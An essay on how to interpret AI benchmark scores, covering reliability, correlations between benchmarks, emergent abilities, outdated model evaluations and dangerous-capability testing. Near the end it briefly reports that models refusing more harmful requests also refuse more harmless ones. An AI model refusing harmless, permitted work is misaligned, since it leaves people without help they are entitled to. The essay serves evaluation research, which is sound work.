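On a given benchmark, each percentage point represents a fixed number of tasks. With 1,000 tasks, a rise from 60% to 70% means 100 more successes, and a rise from 90% to 95% means 50 more. But the first rise removes a quarter of the failures, and the second removes half. A company that pays someone to check every answer may care more about the number of successes, while one that wants to stop checking may care more about the remaining failures.

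### A test that is reliable for some models only

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between models:

reliability = T² / (T² + E²)

Suppose a benchmark has a reliability of 0.95 across all models, meaning that 95% of the variance in scores comes from differences in true ability. If the variance of true ability is 1, the variance of measurement error is about 0.053. Among the top models, the standard deviation of true ability might be only 0.3, which gives a variance of 0.09. With the same measurement error, reliability among them is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.053), or about 0.63.

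The test is as precise as before, but the top models differ less in ability. If abilities and errors are normally distributed, the test puts two randomly chosen models in the right order about 93% of the time across the full range and 79% of the time among the top models. Raising reliability among the top models back to 0.95 would take about 11 times as many items of the same kind. A reliability figure calculated from a wide range of models therefore gives little assurance that the test can correctly rank closely matched top models.

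The measurement error can also differ between groups. On a single benchmark that has become too easy, the error in estimated ability is larger for the best models. Combining many benchmarks can reverse this. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates a price index for AI services, the median standard error of the ability estimates was 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 for the most capable fifth, because developers and leaderboards test the strongest models on more benchmarks. The paper had predicted the opposite because of saturation. If the error among the top models in the example above were half as large, the reliability of their scores would be about 0.87 instead of 0.63.

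### Benchmarks that agree across a wide range of models

Developers of a new benchmark often show that its scores correlate with those on an established one. Readers may then assume that either benchmark would pick out the same best model. But a correlation usually falls when the models become more alike, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. If an evaluator selects models by their scores on one benchmark, the new correlation is:

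r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation across all models, and u is the spread of the selected models' scores on that benchmark as a fraction of the full spread. If r is 0.9 and u is 0.3, r′ is about 0.53. The formula assumes that the two sets of scores follow a straight line, with the same scatter around it everywhere. Selecting models doesn't change the line, so a model that is one point ahead on the first benchmark still has the same expected lead on the second. The correlation falls because the scatter is larger relative to the remaining differences between models.

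In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) measured agreement between dozens of benchmarks, using results up to January 2024. They compared agreement on randomly chosen models with agreement on models next to each other in the ranking. Agreement was lower for neighbouring models, and the gap widened as the groups became smaller. They also found that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models. Newer models should show the same pattern, because the cause is largely arithmetic.

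Small groups of models also make correlations unstable. In the same study, the rank correlation between two chatbot benchmarks ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models the researchers included. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 for 15 models when the true correlation is near zero. With so few models, an observed correlation of 0.3 could easily arise between unrelated benchmarks.

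The correlation between scores on two benchmarks can even change sign depending on which models are included. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined the six benchmarks on a public leaderboard for open models. Across all 4,576 models, scores on mathematics problems (MATH) and on reasoning about short stories (MuSR) had a correlation of about 0.5. Among 188 models with published results for every subtask, the correlation was −0.64.

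Selecting models by a combination of their two scores can explain this reversal, whereas range restriction on one benchmark can't, because r′ always has the same sign as r. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, and an evaluator keeps only models with similar averages across the two, so that the spread of those averages is 0.3 times the original. The correlation becomes about −0.57, because among models with nearly the same average, any model that is better on one benchmark has to be worse on the other. Some selection of this kind is plausible in the group of 188, which over-represents well-known models. Sha and Zhao first attribute the reversal to model size, but their figures don't fully support this, since the correlation was still −0.625 in the small group and 0.32 in the large one after they controlled for size. They also suggest selection and differences in training as causes.

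Correlations between other pairs of benchmarks are much steadier. Scores on MMLU-Pro and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, had a correlation between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups that Sha and Zhao tried. A correlation can therefore stay high when the group of models changes, but an evaluator has to check this in the group being evaluated.

Averaging all the benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. The model with the best average on this leaderboard ranked 441st in mathematics. When Sha and Zhao drew random weights for the six benchmarks, a different model came first 38% of the time.

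A similar contrast exists among the strongest models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. Across all 34 models, the scores had a correlation of 0.72, but predictions of a model's GPQA score from its coding score still had a margin of 16 points either way. The correlation was 0.69 without the weakest coders, but this excluded only two models, so it hardly tested how a narrower range of coding scores would affect the correlation. These figures don't depend on Amin's theory of why models differ, which relies on loose analogies with physics.

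### What a high correlation measures

Benchmark scores can also correlate because newer models are better at most things. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so sharing a category added only a little to the correlation.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how much of this agreement is related to model release dates. Across 96 model configurations, the 12 benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the main factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

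Removing the effect of release date also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because developers have learned how to train them. But knowing that all of this month's models are better than last year's doesn't help a buyer choose among them. When part of the correlation between two benchmarks comes from release date, it therefore overstates how well one can stand in for the other.

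Zhu also tested whether four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use measure something that the other eight don't. The factor analysis found no separate "economic" ability. Yet three factors predicted scores on these four benchmarks slightly better than one did, at least with the linear methods that worked best, and the advantage extended to the other benchmarks. So a single index misses some information, but that information isn't specific to economic work. The 96 configurations include the same models at different reasoning settings, so they provide less independent evidence than 96 different models would.

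The way a benchmark is scored can predict its correlation with other benchmarks better than its subject does. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that benchmarks of reasoning and of knowledge correlated about as strongly with each other as with benchmarks of their own kind. This held for models released before and after October 2024. In a regression on three groups of benchmarks (reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests), sharing a score format was a stronger predictor of correlation than sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks scored by an AI judge and all others, only a shared format predicted correlation.

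These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, a range so wide that the large models will beat the small ones at nearly everything. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for this advantage. Two skills can be hard to tell apart in such a group even if they vary separately among models of the same size.

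### A score of zero

A model can score zero because it lacks the ability being tested or because the test is too coarse to detect that ability. This distinction was part of a debate among researchers in 2022 and 2023 over whether language models gain abilities suddenly.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems was close to zero in small versions of the model and rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The paper argued that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

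Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. If an answer has L digits, the chance of getting each one right is p, and the digits are independent, then:

chance of a fully correct answer = p^L

The table applies this to answers with five digits.

| Chance of getting each digit right | All five digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
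|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 40% | 1.0% | 3 |
| 60% | 7.8% | 2 |
| 80% | 32.8% | 1 |
| 95% | 77.4% | 0.25 |

As the chance of getting each digit right rises from 20% to 80% in equal steps, the number of wrong digits falls steadily. But exact-match accuracy, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer, rises by 1 point, then 7, then 25. The model improves at every step, but someone who saw only the exact-match scores would think the ability had appeared between the third row and the fourth.

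A small test can hide early progress. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 37% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems and found that every GPT-3 model they tested did better than chance, even when only fully correct answers counted. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests.

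Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can disguise gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought the scoring rule didn't fully explain the jumps in scores, because jumps also appeared on some classification tasks, which have no long answers to get partly right.

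Later work has supported both sides:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted results against the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during training, instead of against model size. On MMLU and a Chinese equivalent, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. This was also true of continuous measures, such as the probability of the correct answer.
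- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% for four increasingly large models would fall below their threshold, although the last step is plainly a jump.
- *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes methods that predict apparently sudden gains. One samples so many answers that even tiny success rates in small models become measurable. Another fine-tunes small models so that the ability appears earlier.
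- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These describe the text that a model produces, so they say little about jumps in benchmark scores.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Part of the disagreement is about what should count as a jump. The sharp rise is real for a user who needs a correct sum, because four correct digits out of five are useless to them, but a researcher forecasting the next model needs the smoother measure.

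Neither view supports treating a score of zero or chance level as proof that an ability is absent or out of reach. Wei and colleagues give an example from Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be why. PaLM, a larger model with a broadly similar design, later scored above chance without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

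### From one model to "AI"

A failure is also evidence about only the model and settings that produced it. Academic papers often draw broader conclusions, and better models are available by the time people read them.

Gringras and Salahshoor measured this in *Frontier Lag* (2026), which covers research on how well language models perform in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They found 18,574 papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of these, they could use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare the tested models with the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

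The median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Based on Epoch's published slopes, a model that gained 10.45 points would go from 50% to about 70% on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 50% to about 90% on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles.

The typical paper tested models that were already behind the best ones, but the size of the gap is less certain. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI value, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that report dates may also be more careful about choosing current models, so the gap for the rest could be larger.

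An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. A reader who sees that "AI" fails at a diagnosis task may not know that the evidence comes from a small, cheap model answering without tools.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and they caution that a study's findings are not necessarily wrong because it tested a model well behind the best one. Some failures would probably persist in newer models. But failures are more likely than successes to go out of date, because the next release may solve a task that an older model failed, while a success in a fair test still shows that AI can do the task under those conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting which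 model a study tested and how.

### Tests that can no longer rule out a danger

These errors matter most when a developer uses a test to decide whether a model is safe to release. A common argument is that a model cannot do a dangerous task if it fails easier ones. This argument works only if the failures reflect what the model can do. A model that fails all of 50 tasks could still have a true success rate of almost 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, someone who made ten independent attempts at a task would have about a 45% chance of at least one success.

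Better prompting, tools or scaffolds could raise the rate further. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR's finding that, on some agent tasks, these choices affected results more than changing the model version did. A low score is therefore evidence of safety only if the developer has tried hard to raise it.

Once models pass the easier tasks, the argument no longer works, but passing doesn't prove that they are dangerous. A model that scores 98% on a test of laboratory knowledge may be unable to guide a novice through an experiment, or it may be able to do far more. The developer can build harder tests, run trials with people, or apply the safeguards that a dangerous model would need. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could seriously help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or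 nuclear weapon, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for its earlier models.

Scores on tests of a model's behaviour need similar care. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that results on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. Accuracy on BBQ correlated with reasoning ability, as it did in Ai2's analysis, yet BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in developers' recent release reports. A developer could therefore report less bias when its model had mainly become better at reading the questions. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a higher refusal score may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

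### What a plain score does report

A percentage score is still meaningful. If every model attempts the same items under the same procedure, each model's score is its actual success rate on those items in that test. That rate doesn't depend on an assumed response curve, a single underlying ability or which other models took part.

Plain scores can also rank models well. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated 12 language models that all attempted the same eight tasks, and the average score and the 2PL both ranked them in exactly the true order. The average did worse when results were missing. In a simulation of eight security products tested against six kinds of attack, a third of the results were missing, and one weak product had faced only easy attacks. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.81 for the average and 1.00 for the 2PL.

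Kang generated all the answers from the 2PL, which gives that method an advantage it may not have on real data. But the problem with incomplete results doesn't depend on the 2PL, because a model that skips the hard tasks will have a higher average than an equally able model that attempts them. If the results are complete, an evaluator who wants to know how many of these tasks a model can do has little need for a method more complicated than the average.

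A plain score is most useful when the test tasks are close to the work someone wants done. If a company tests a model on a random sample of its own invoices and the model processes 95% of them correctly, the company can expect about 50 errors in the next 1,000 similar invoices. That estimate stays valid when another developer releases a model that scores 99%, as long as the type of invoices, the company's model and its settings stay the same.
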